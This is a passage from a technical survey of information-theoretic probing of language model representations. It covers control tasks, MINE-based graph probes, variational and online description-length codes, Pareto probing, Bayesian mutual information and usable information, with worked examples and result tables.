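Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They restate selectivity in terms of cross-entropy, as the loss on the control task minus the loss on the real task. Its error as an estimate of mutual information then has the same form as the gain's error. It is the KL divergence of the probe on the real task minus that of the probe on the control task, plus a constant. They conclude that if the randomisation is perfect, selectivity and gain differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

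Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task they are not, because the word determines its label and the representation largely determines the word. A linear probe on ELMo predicted 71.2% of the labels correctly, which would be impossible if the two were independent. The resulting error is the same for all probes on one representation, but it can differ between representations. The proof of equivalence also assumes that the control function's output carries no information about the tag, whereas fastText and one-hot vectors preserve the word's identity by design.

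To test the equivalence, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by each criterion in English, French and Spanish. The Spearman correlation between the rankings (1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They still write that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations were just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18, when they measured a single type of control in both accuracy and cross-entropy. The more natural conclusion is that none of these rankings agree much, and that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy can change which probe looks best.

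### From tags to whole graphs

Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, extended the approach from single labels, such as parts of speech, to the structure of whole sentences. They probed BERT for dependency trees, which link each word to its grammatical parent, and Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs, which link the concepts in a sentence by their roles in its meaning. There are too many possible graphs of either kind to treat each one as a label, so they used DeepWalk, which takes random walks through a graph and gives nearby nodes similar vectors.

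A second neural network then estimates the mutual information between the word representations $X$ and the graph vectors $Z$. The network computes a score $F(x,z)$ and trains to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\text{true pairs}}[F]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{random pairs}}\left[e^{F}\right].$$

The result is large when the network can distinguish a word paired with its own position in the graph from one paired at random. Different types of graph have different entropies, so Hou and Sachan convert the estimate $\hat I(X;Z)$ into a relative score,

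$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{\hat I(X;Z)-\hat I(N;Z)}{\hat I(Z;Z)-\hat I(N;Z)},$$

where $N$ is random noise. A score of 0 means that the representations do no better than noise, and a score of 1 that they do as well as the graph vectors themselves.

BERT scored high on dependency trees and lower on meaning graphs. Its score on trees fell in the upper layers, especially in the larger version of BERT, while its score on meaning graphs stayed steady across layers. Two types of word vector that ignore context scored lower than BERT on trees, but the gap was small for meaning graphs.

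Hou and Sachan's second method, Worm's Eye, adds noise to the graph vectors of particular words and measures how far the mutual information falls. Among five parts of speech, the fall was largest for singular proper nouns and smallest for plural nouns. Among five grammatical relations, it was smallest for subjects.

They argue that this is more reliable than training classifiers to predict the graph, because the classifiers' results depended mainly on their depth. A linear classifier could not reconstruct the trees even from their own graph vectors. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a real link above a false one, was 0.56, compared with 0.98 for a network with four hidden layers.

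But Hou and Sachan's own estimate also depends on a trained network, a version of MINE. Poole and colleagues found that MINE, as researchers usually run it, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. Hou and Sachan train and evaluate the network on the same sentences, so overfitting could raise the estimates. The top of their scale is the mutual information of a continuous vector with itself, which is infinite, so they add a little noise to make it finite. This makes the top of the scale partly arbitrary, and the amount of noise affects every score. The graph vectors leave out the direction and label of each link, and may lose other structure.

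Theorem 1 also implies that if every BERT layer keeps sentences distinct, every layer contains the same information about the tree. In that case, the score falls in the upper layers because the tree is harder for the estimator to extract from them, not because BERT has discarded it.

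## Probing by description length (Voita and Titov, 2020)

Pimentel and colleagues suspected that training makes linguistic information easier to extract, but they didn't define "ease of extraction". In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure it with codelength, the number of bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels. A large probe that reaches high accuracy by memorising therefore scores worse than a simple probe that is equally accurate.

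### Sending the labels to Bob

The setting comes from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), a paper on image classifiers. Alice has the representation and tag of every word in a corpus. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. The uniform code, which requires no probe, treats all $K$ possible tags as equally likely and uses $\log_2 K$ bits for each.

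Now suppose that Alice and Bob share a trained probe. Shannon showed that they can then use a code in which a tag costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability that the probe gave to it. For $n$ words, the total is

$$L_q=-\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2 q(t_i\mid r_i),$$

plus at most one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by $n$, so training a probe to lower its loss is the same as training it to shorten the message. Nobody actually sends a message, because the theoretical length is all that a researcher needs.

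But Bob does not have the trained probe, and he can't train it without the labels. If the bits needed to send the probe didn't count, Alice could choose one that had memorised every tag in the corpus, and the labels would then add nothing to the description length. The description length must therefore account for the probe too, and there are two ways to do this.

### The variational code

The sender could simply transmit the probe's weights and then the labels. The main probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 66 million bits, almost 13 times as many as sending all the labels with the uniform code.

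Most of that precision is unnecessary. With the variational code, Alice sends each weight only as precisely as the labels require. She and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$. Alice then finds a second distribution, $\beta(\theta)$, which is wide for weights whose exact values hardly matter. The cost has three parts:

1. Alice draws $\theta$ at random from $\beta$ and sends it with precision $\epsilon$. For $m$ weights, this costs $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ bits.
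2. She sends the labels using the probe with those weights, which costs $-\sum_i\log_2 p_\theta(t_i\mid r_i)$ bits.
3. She gets a refund. Drawing $\theta$ uses up $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\,\epsilon^m)$ random bits, and she can take these from some other message that she wants to send to Bob. Once Bob has the labels, he can repeat the training, find $\beta$ and work out which bits she used.

The precision $\epsilon$ cancels when we subtract the refund. Averaging over $\beta$ gives

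$$L^{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2 p_\theta(t_i\mid r_i).$$

The KL term is the description length of the probe, in bits. For example, a single weight might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight must be 1, give or take 0.25, describing it takes 2.05 bits. If it must be within about 0.01 of 1, describing it takes 6.64 bits. If any value that the prior allows will do, $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ and the weight adds no bits.

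Training minimises the combined code length of the labels and the probe's weights, so a more complex probe is worthwhile only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than it lengthens the code for the weights. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights of zero, which also prunes units the probe does not need.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting values, its training algorithm and a series of block boundaries $n_1<n_2<\dots<n_S=n$. Alice sends the first $n_1$ labels with the uniform code. Both of them train a probe on those labels, and since every step is the same, they get identical probes. Alice uses this probe to send the next block, after which they both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and so on. Writing $q_j$ for the probe trained on the first $n_j$ labels,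 the total is

$$L^{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2K-\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}}\log_2 q_j(t_i\mid r_i).$$

Voita and Titov send the first 0.1% of the corpus with the uniform code and then roughly double the total sent at each step, so the last block contains half of the corpus.

Imagine 1,000 occurrences of *love*, each a noun or a verb, and two models whose representations of the word differ:

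| Occurrences | Model A, bits per label | Model A, total | Model B, bits per label | Model B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.90 | 180 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.50 | 300 | 0.50 | 300 |
| All | | 600 | | 675 |

The last probes do equally well, so an ordinary test would show no difference between the models. Model B's code is 75 bits longer because its probes needed more examples to perform that well.

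The online code has no explicit term for the probe, but we can calculate one by subtracting the total loss of a probe trained on all the labels from the total code length. If that probe had a loss of 0.48 bits per label for model A, Alice could send the labels in 480 bits to a Bob who already had the probe. The remaining 120 bits of the total code length are the description length of the probe.

### Why codelength measures both information and effort

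No code can on average use fewer bits per label than the conditional entropy $H(T\mid R)$. The saving, compared with a code that knows only how common each tag is, therefore has a limit:

$$n\,H(T)-\mathbb E[L]\;\le\;n\,I(T;R).$$

A representation must have high mutual information with the tags for the code to be short, but that isn't enough. Splitting each probe's cross-entropy into the conditional entropy and a KL error, as before, gives

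$$\mathbb E[L^{\text{online}}]=n\,H(T\mid R)+n_1\big(\log_2K-H(T\mid R)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}(n_{j+1}-n_j)\,\mathrm{KL}_j,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average error of probe $q_j$ on new text. The first term depends only on how much information the representation carries. The others are the cost of learning to read it. If the true conditional entropy for *love* is 0.469 bits in both models, 469 bits of each code are unavoidable, and learning costs 131 bits for model A and 206 for model B.

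Pimentel and colleagues use the best available probe to minimise the KL error, whereas codelength by design includes the errors of earlier, less well-trained probes. The published version of *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* presents codelength as the missing definition of extraction effort, which it measures by the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The bits needed to encode the labels relate to mutual information.

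If the probe can eventually learn the true distribution, then as the corpus grows, learning accounts for a smaller and smaller share of the total codelength, and the codelength per label approaches $H(T\mid R)$. With unlimited data, we would therefore learn no more about the network from codelength per label than from a perfect probe.

### ELMo and the Penn Treebank

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, including the control task with a random tag for each word type. The training data came from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English, and had 950,028 words with 45 possible tags. They used a large probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which ignores context. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second, with codelengths in kbits:

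| Layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

To compare these figures with the uniform code, multiply the number of labels by the cost of each:

$$950{,}028\times\log_2 45\approx 5{,}217{,}400\ \text{bits}\approx 5{,}095\ \text{kbits}.$$

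The published compression figures match only if a kbit is 1,024 bits. At layer 1, the variational code compresses the real tags by a factor of about 60 (5,095 / 85) and the random control tags by a factor of about 11 (5,095 / 470). It uses 0.09 bits per real tag and 0.51 bits per control tag.

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, as expected, since only the real tags depend on context. The random tags still need a longer code, 1.64 times as long with the variational code and 1.75 times with the online code. Both ratios are below the minimum of two that Voita and Titov give for the control task.

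Part of this difference comes from the control task itself. Random tags cannot be compressed, so any code must specify the tag of every word type in the corpus. With 40,000 word types and 4 bits per tag, for example, this takes 156 kbits however good the representation is. A longer code for the control task is therefore weak evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech.

Comparing layers is more informative, because this minimum is the same for all of them. The code for the control task grows from 267 kbits at layer 0 to 612 kbits at layer 2, so word identity must be harder to extract from the higher layers. For the real tags, accuracy differs by only 0.2 percentage points between layers 1 and 2, but the variational code is about 21% longer for layer 2.

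The variational code also produces a pruned probe that researchers can inspect. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the control task kept 272 and 260. Counting only connections between surviving units, the probe for the real tags has about 40,000 weights and the control probe has about 307,000. Hewitt and Liang had looked for a suitably small probe by hand.

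### Random networks

A representation from an untrained network can also support an accurate probe. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones and compared the result with the trained model on seven tasks. These are the online codelengths in kbits, with both versions of ELMo at layer 1:

| Task | Embedding layer | Random ELMo | Trained ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
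| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations between nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

Semantic role labeling requires the probe to determine who did what to whom, and coreference requires it to determine whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the random network's code was 53% longer.

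The random network still has trained word vectors, and its random layers mix in information about neighbouring words. This helps on every task except coreference, where the random network's code is longer than the embedding layer's. Voita and Titov write that the gain from using context is at most half as large for the random network as for the trained one. They measure this gain by the compression factor. For part of speech, the factor rises from 24.5 at the embedding layer to 38.5 with random layers and 58.8 with trained ones. In bits, however, random layers save 168 kbits and trained layers save 270, so the random network achieves 62% of the trained network's saving. Even by the compression factor, the claim does not hold for dependency labels at layer 2, where the factor rises from 6.4 to 10.6 with random layers and 13.7 with trained ones.

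### How stable the results are

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the control task always had the longer code. Code lengths for the real tags varied little between probes, ranging at layer 1 from 82 to 85 kbits with the variational code and from 87 to 96 kbits with the online code. Both codes ranked the three layers in the same order for every probe.

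The codes for the control task changed much more. With one hidden layer, shrinking the probe from 1,000 units to 50 raised the online code at layer 1 from 477 to 790 kbits, presumably because the small probe could not memorise all the random tags. The difference in bits between the two tasks therefore still depends on the choice of probe size, as selectivity does.

Codelength also varied less than accuracy with the random seed. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). The layers' codelengths differed clearly over five seeds.

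The two codes mostly agree, and Voita and Titov conclude that learning from little data and managing with a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity in the data. But the codes conflict for coreference at layer 2, where the random network has a shorter variational code than the trained one (54.3 kbits against 56.8) but a longer online code (65 against 55). Blier and Ollivier had found much larger discrepancies on images. Their best variational code was more than five times as long as their best online code for MNIST, and about twice as long for CIFAR-10. Voita and Titov suggest that the earlier variational method caused these discrepancies.

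### What remains arbitrary

When researchers report a minimum description length, they have computed the length of one particular code. That length depends on what Alice and Bob agree on in advance, as well as on the labels and the representations.

For the variational code, this includes the prior. A prior concentrated on the weights of a good part-of-speech tagger would let that tagger add almost nothing to the code length. The choice among ordinary priors may matter less, since Blier and Ollivier tried several and got similar results. They thought imperfect training or too simple a family of distributions for $\beta$ was a more likely reason for their long codes.

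The online code depends on the training procedure. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, applied three standard or new training techniques to an image classifier and shortened its code for CIFAR-10 from 32,400 to 23,300 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) without changing the images or labels. This 28% reduction is larger than the difference between ELMo's layers 1 and 2, so a comparison of layers could be misleading if the training suited one layer better than another.

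The code length also depends on how the labels are divided into blocks. In the example of *love*, the last probe learns from 400 labels and then encodes the other 600. If Alice and Bob trained another probe after 700 labels, and it encoded the remaining 300 at 0.48 bits each, model A's total would drop from 600 bits to 594. Bornschein and colleagues found that updating a network continuously, while reusing old examples, usually gave shorter codes than retraining it at a few fixed points with the same amount of computation.

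Early blocks can take especially many bits to encode, because a large network trained on few examples may assign high probability to wrong labels. After 1,000 examples, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded new CIFAR-10 labels in fewer bits than the uniform code, but its total codelength did not fall below the uniform code's until 5,000. They reduced this problem by switching between models as the data grew. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) applies the same idea to probes, combining several so that the result depends less on the choice of any one.

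The amount of data can even reverse a ranking of layers. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, used the same ELMo part-of-speech task with different numbers of examples. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's was 76% longer.

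As an alternative, Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and add up only the cost above it:

$$\mathrm{SDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{loss}_i-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\mathrm{loss}_i$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples. They call this surplus description length. If the loss never rises with more data, the sum stops growing once the probe reaches the target, so a larger corpus does not change the result. They also count how many examples the probe needs to get there. For a target of 0.1, this was about 238,000 for layer 1 and 475,000 for layer 2, while layer 0 did not reach the target with the available data. With only 461 examples, no layer reached it, so the method gave lower bounds and no ranking.

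This removes the dependence on corpus size, but the researcher now has to choose $\varepsilon$. The result still depends on the probe and its training, as Whitney and colleagues acknowledge.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly used the online code, perhaps because it works with an ordinary probe. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to look for information about gender, on the grounds that the results of traditional probes depend too much on their settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to look for phonological features in much more specialised networks, which learn how words change their form. It reports the compression factor to compare languages with different amounts of data, but a larger dataset can raise the factor by itself, because the extra bits needed while the probe is learning are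 spread over more labels.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe to test explanations rather than linguistic labels. The explanations highlight the parts of a text that a language model relied on, and the probe measures how much they help to predict the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes the same kind of probe.

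*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends the online code for studying fine-tuning, in which the network's own weights change. A large network's parameter count is a poor measure of how complex its learned behaviour is, and the online code doesn't need such a measure because Alice never has to send the parameters.

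## Information for an observer with limited data (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021)

By Shannon's definitions, BERT's representations carry as much information about syntax as the sentences themselves, provided that BERT never gives two sentences the same representation. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) argue that this unhelpful result arises because mutual information measures the most that anyone could learn about a syntactic tag from a representation. Learning that much requires knowing the true distribution of both, and an observer who knows it doesn't need BERT, because they could predict the tags equally well from the raw text. A researcher with a few hundred labelled examples doesn't know the true distribution, and may find BERT's representations very useful. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore define a measure of information that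 depends on how much data the observer has seen.

### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) had proposed another solution. They agreed that choosing the most accurate probe reveals nothing about the representation, but argued that choosing the simplest probe is no better. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, so one-hot vectors would score best. They concluded that researchers should consider accuracy and complexity together.

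A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for a representation form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, is the representation's score. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and one probe reaches 80% accuracy with a complexity of 0.2 while another reaches 90% with 0.5. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69. Adding a probe with 85% accuracy and a complexity of 0.6 would not change it, because the 90% probe is both simpler and more accurate.

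For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix (the number of independent directions in the representation that the probe uses) or by its nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights. For neural probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this method gives different labels to different occurrences of the same word and uses accuracy on the training set.

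On part of speech, BERT did surprisingly badly. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors between them beat it at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blamed the task. Simply giving each word its most common tag from the training data was 86% accurate in English and 72% in Marathi. They called for harder tasks, and tried dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find every word's grammatical parent. These are the hypervolumes, with complexity measured by memorisation:

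| Language | Random vector per word | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT is clearly ahead in Basque, English and Finnish, but slightly behind fastText in Marathi, which has very little annotated text.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, object that the hypervolume depends on the choice of complexity measure. The part-of-speech results support this. In Finnish, fastText has a higher hypervolume than BERT with the nuclear norm (0.90 to 0.86), but a lower one with the rank (0.78 to 0.80).

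### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell limit the data instead of the probe. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, an idealised learner that consists of a family of predictors with parameters $\theta$ and a prior, which says how plausible each setting of the parameters is before the agent sees any data. After $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$, the agent gives more weight to the settings that predicted those examples well. It then predicts the tag $t$ of a new word with representation $r$ by averaging over all the settings:

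$$p_\theta(t\mid r,d_N)=\int p_\theta(t\mid r,\theta)\,p_\theta(\theta\mid d_N)\,d\theta.$$

The agent also predicts tags without looking at the representation. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the cross-entropies of these two kinds of prediction:

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N).$$

Both cross-entropies are averages over the true frequencies of tags and representations, so the measure is how much the representation actually improves the agent's predictions. The arrow marks the direction, which can affect the value. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the measure is symmetric for every true distribution only if the agent's beliefs obey Bayes' rule.

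Splitting each cross-entropy into an entropy and a KL error gives

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=I(T;R)-\mathrm{KL}_{T\mid R}+\mathrm{KL}_T,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{T\mid R}$ is the agent's error with the representation and $\mathrm{KL}_T$ is its error without it. The estimated gain in the 2020 work on mutual information had the same form, but there the KL terms were flaws in an estimate. Here they are part of what the researcher wants to measure.

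Tag frequencies are easy to learn, so $\mathrm{KL}_T$ is usually small and the Bayesian measure is usually below the true mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the measure can't exceed the true value if the agent's prediction without the representation is at least as good as the average of its predictions with it. Without that condition, it can. Suppose half of all tags are nouns and the representation has no information about the tags, so the true mutual information is zero. An agent that expects 90% nouns without the representation, but 50% with it, has a Bayesian mutual information of 0.74 bits.

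### More data, processing and misleading information

Shannon's framework treats the distribution as known, so further examples drawn from it add no information, but they do for a Bayesian agent. Suppose the representation of *love* has only two values, A and B. The word is a noun 90% of the time with A and a verb 90% of the time with B. An agent that starts with no preference predicts 50% for each tag in both cases, so its Bayesian mutual information is zero. It then sees eight examples of each value, and for each value, seven of the eight have the more likely tag. If the agent adds one imaginary example of each tag to its counts, it predicts the more likely tag with a probability of 8/10. Its cross-entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.522, and its Bayesian mutual information rises to 0.478 bits. With more data, the Bayesian mutual information approaches the true value of 0.531 bits.

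Processing a representation can also increase its Bayesian mutual information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for Shannon's mutual information. Suppose that a representation is a single number, 3 for half of the words and 5 for the rest. Words with numbers above a threshold of 4 are nouns, and the others are verbs. The agent knows this rule but not the threshold, which it considers equally likely to be 4 or 6. If it sees a 3, it can conclude that the word is a verb, but if it sees a 5, it remains undecided. Its average cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, compared with 1 bit without the number, so the Bayesian mutual information is 0.5 bits.

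If we subtract 4 from every number and tell the agent that positive numbers mean nouns, the Bayesian mutual information rises to 1 bit, although the Shannon mutual information was already 1 bit. The subtraction supplies knowledge that the agent lacked, as pre-training does when it turns text into more convenient vectors. Pimentel and Cotterell's proof uses the same idea, with an unknown mean in place of the threshold. The advantage disappears once the agent has enough data, and in this example a single labelled 5 would reveal the threshold.

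Finally, information can hurt. Pimentel and Cotterell imagine two unrelated variables with equally likely classes, and an agent whose prior makes it expect them to match. With two classes, it gives a probability of 2/3 to a match, and its cross-entropy is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac13=1.085\text{ bits}.$$

Without the other variable, the agent's cross-entropy would be only 1 bit, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. An older measure, which averages over the agent's own beliefs instead of the true frequencies, would give about +0.082 bits, because the agent has become more confident even though it has learned nothing true.

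### Learning curves in four languages

Pimentel and Cotterell tested the measure on part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. For English they compared BERT with two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and for the other languages they used multilingual BERT. Their baselines were fastText and a fixed random vector for each word.

Pimentel and Cotterell ran 50 experiments per language and task, with training sets that grew from a single example to the whole corpus. For each experiment, they randomly chose a probe design with up to two hidden layers and trained it separately on every representation. They plotted Pareto curves of Bayesian mutual information against the number of examples.

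For part of speech, the random vectors needed far more data than fastText but slowly caught up, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this, because both carry the same mutual information with the tag and only the speed of learning differs. Among the contextual models, ALBERT did best in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText.

For dependency labels in English, the contextual models had negative Bayesian mutual information when there was little data, so predicting from label frequencies alone would have worked better than using the models' representations. The value for fastText stayed positive. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that probes with weak priors easily overfit representations with many dimensions. The curves for dependency labels were still rising at the largest data sizes, whereas those for part of speech had nearly levelled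 off in every language but Marathi.

They define ease of extraction by how quickly such a curve rises, so they don't have to decide what makes a probe complex. They also reject the conclusion from *Pareto Probing* that predicting part of speech is too easy, because it is hard enough when the probe has few examples.

Pimentel and Cotterell's probes only approximated Bayesian agents. A full Bayesian agent would average over every possible setting of a neural network's weights, which is infeasible, so the probes used only the single most plausible setting. Averaging would probably make them less overconfident after a few examples, so part of the negative information may come from this approximation rather than from the representations.

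Small differences between the curves also call for caution, because each data size had only one probe design. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) suggests running a pilot study and using half the observed difference between two probing set-ups to calculate how many training examples a reliable comparison needs.

Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, used the measure alongside two other kinds of probing to study networks that process molecules. They found that untrained networks encoded some chemical properties as well as trained ones did. They describe the measure as symmetric but do not mention the condition on the agent's beliefs.

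### How much depends on the prior

*Pareto Probing* had criticised description length because its results depend on a prior, which a researcher can adjust to favour particular probes. Bayesian mutual information has the same weakness. In the example of *love*, the prior consisted of one imaginary example per tag. This is the Bayesian mutual information, in bits, for other numbers of imaginary examples:

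| Imaginary examples per tag | 16 real examples, two exceptions | 16 real examples, no exceptions | 1,600 real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.034 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.217 | 0.278 | 0.530 |

An exception is an occurrence with the less likely tag, and the last column assumes that exactly 10% of occurrences are exceptions. The prior can matter a lot with 16 examples, when luck determines which prior does best, but it hardly matters with 1,600.

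Pimentel and Cotterell prove a general version of this convergence. If one of the agent's predictors matches the true distribution, and some technical conditions hold, the Bayesian measure approaches Shannon's mutual information. If none matches it, the measure approaches usable information, the amount that the agent's family of predictors can extract. In the first case, the prior's influence fades only as the measure approaches mutual information, which is the same for BERT's representation as for the sentence itself. The prior therefore matters most in the part of the curve that reveals most about the representation.

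Pimentel and Cotterell chose priors that make all tags equally likely at the start, so every curve begins at zero, but this does not determine how quickly the agent should update its beliefs. For the weights of the neural probes, they used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Under this prior, a weight of 5 is 88% as plausible as a weight of 0, so the prior does little to constrain a probe. Its effect also depends on the scale of the representation. If every number in a representation doubles, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, which are more plausible under the prior.

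Immer and colleagues use the data to choose the prior. For each representation, they try linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, with different strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts as a prior. They keep the combination with the highest evidence, which is the probability that the prior and the representation together give to all the labels before training. Evidence is low if the prior spreads its probability over almost every possible labelling, or if it is so restrictive that it gives the real labels little probability.

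In Pimentel and Cotterell's experiments, even a linear probe on BERT overfitted German part-of-speech tags when the weight decay was too weak. The best type of probe varied between tasks and representations. With the prior chosen this way, random vectors never beat pre-trained ones. FastText was better than BERT for tense and for every word-level property tested in Turkish, but BERT was better for dependency labels in all six languages. The method replaces a single prior with a list of candidates, so the result depends on which candidates are included.

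### The same curve as the online code

Suppose that Alice and Bob use a Bayesian agent for the online code and update it after every label. The expected codelength is then the sum of the agent's cross-entropies, one for each label. They could also send the labels without using the representations, and subtracting the two codelengths gives

$$\mathbb E[L_{\text{without }R}]-\mathbb E[L_{\text{with }R}]=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_{n-1})\big].$$

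Bayesian mutual information is therefore the number of bits that the representation saves in encoding the next label, and the online code sums these savings over all the labels.

In the earlier example of 1,000 occurrences of *love*, model A saves 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 bits per label in the four successive blocks, or 400 bits in total. Model B saves 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, or 325 bits, although both models have the same Bayesian mutual information in the last block. Whitney and colleagues illustrate the difference by plotting a probe's loss against the number of examples. Codelength is the area under the curve, and the loss at one data size is a single point on it.

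The evidence that Immer and colleagues use is related to the same curve. It is the probability of all the labels together, which equals the product of the probabilities the agent assigns to each label after seeing the previous ones. The negative logarithm of the evidence is therefore the codelength of an agent that updates after every label.

Pimentel and Cotterell argue that their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is better than codelength because it converges as the corpus grows, while codelength grows without limit. This is not a strong reason, since codelength per label converges too. They also show that surplus description length, Whitney and colleagues' alternative, can grow without limit. In their analysis, it equals the information that the data gives the agent about its own parameters, which can be infinite because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits.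 But this result applies only to the version that subtracts the true conditional entropy, not to the one with a higher target loss.

### Limits other than data

A curve based on a few hundred labelled examples shows how useful a representation is to someone training a new classifier. It does not show how useful the representation is to the network's own later layers, which have already learned from vast amounts of text. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the representation, so that it measures how much information that component could use.

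Bayesian mutual information also doesn't account for how much computation an observer needs. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message that contains the enemy's plan in encrypted form. The mutual information between the message and the plan is high, but breaking the code could take an enormous amount of computing. An ideal Bayesian agent has no computing limit, so it could consider every possible key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) instead limits the observer's computing time. Its method finds the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit, counting both the program and the data encoded using it. The length of the program, which the paper calls epiplexity, measures the structure that such an observer can find, and the rest of the description measures what still looks random.

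## Usable information beyond a baseline (Hewitt et al., 2021)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) argues that mutual information is the wrong quantity for probing. It gives the example of an encrypted news article, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the original does, even though a reader without the key can't tell what it is about. Similarly, if BERT gives every sentence its own representation, a code that numbered the sentences would have the same mutual information with any linguistic property as BERT does.

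Hewitt et al. measure usable information, which is the information that a specified family of predictors can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defined it for a single input. Hewitt et al. extended the definition to several inputs, so that a researcher can measure what a representation adds to a baseline such as the word itself.

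### A stated family of predictors

A predictive family $\mathcal V$ is a set of functions that turn a representation $r$ into probabilities for a tag $t$. It might contain all linear classifiers, for example. The remaining uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the best predictor in the family,

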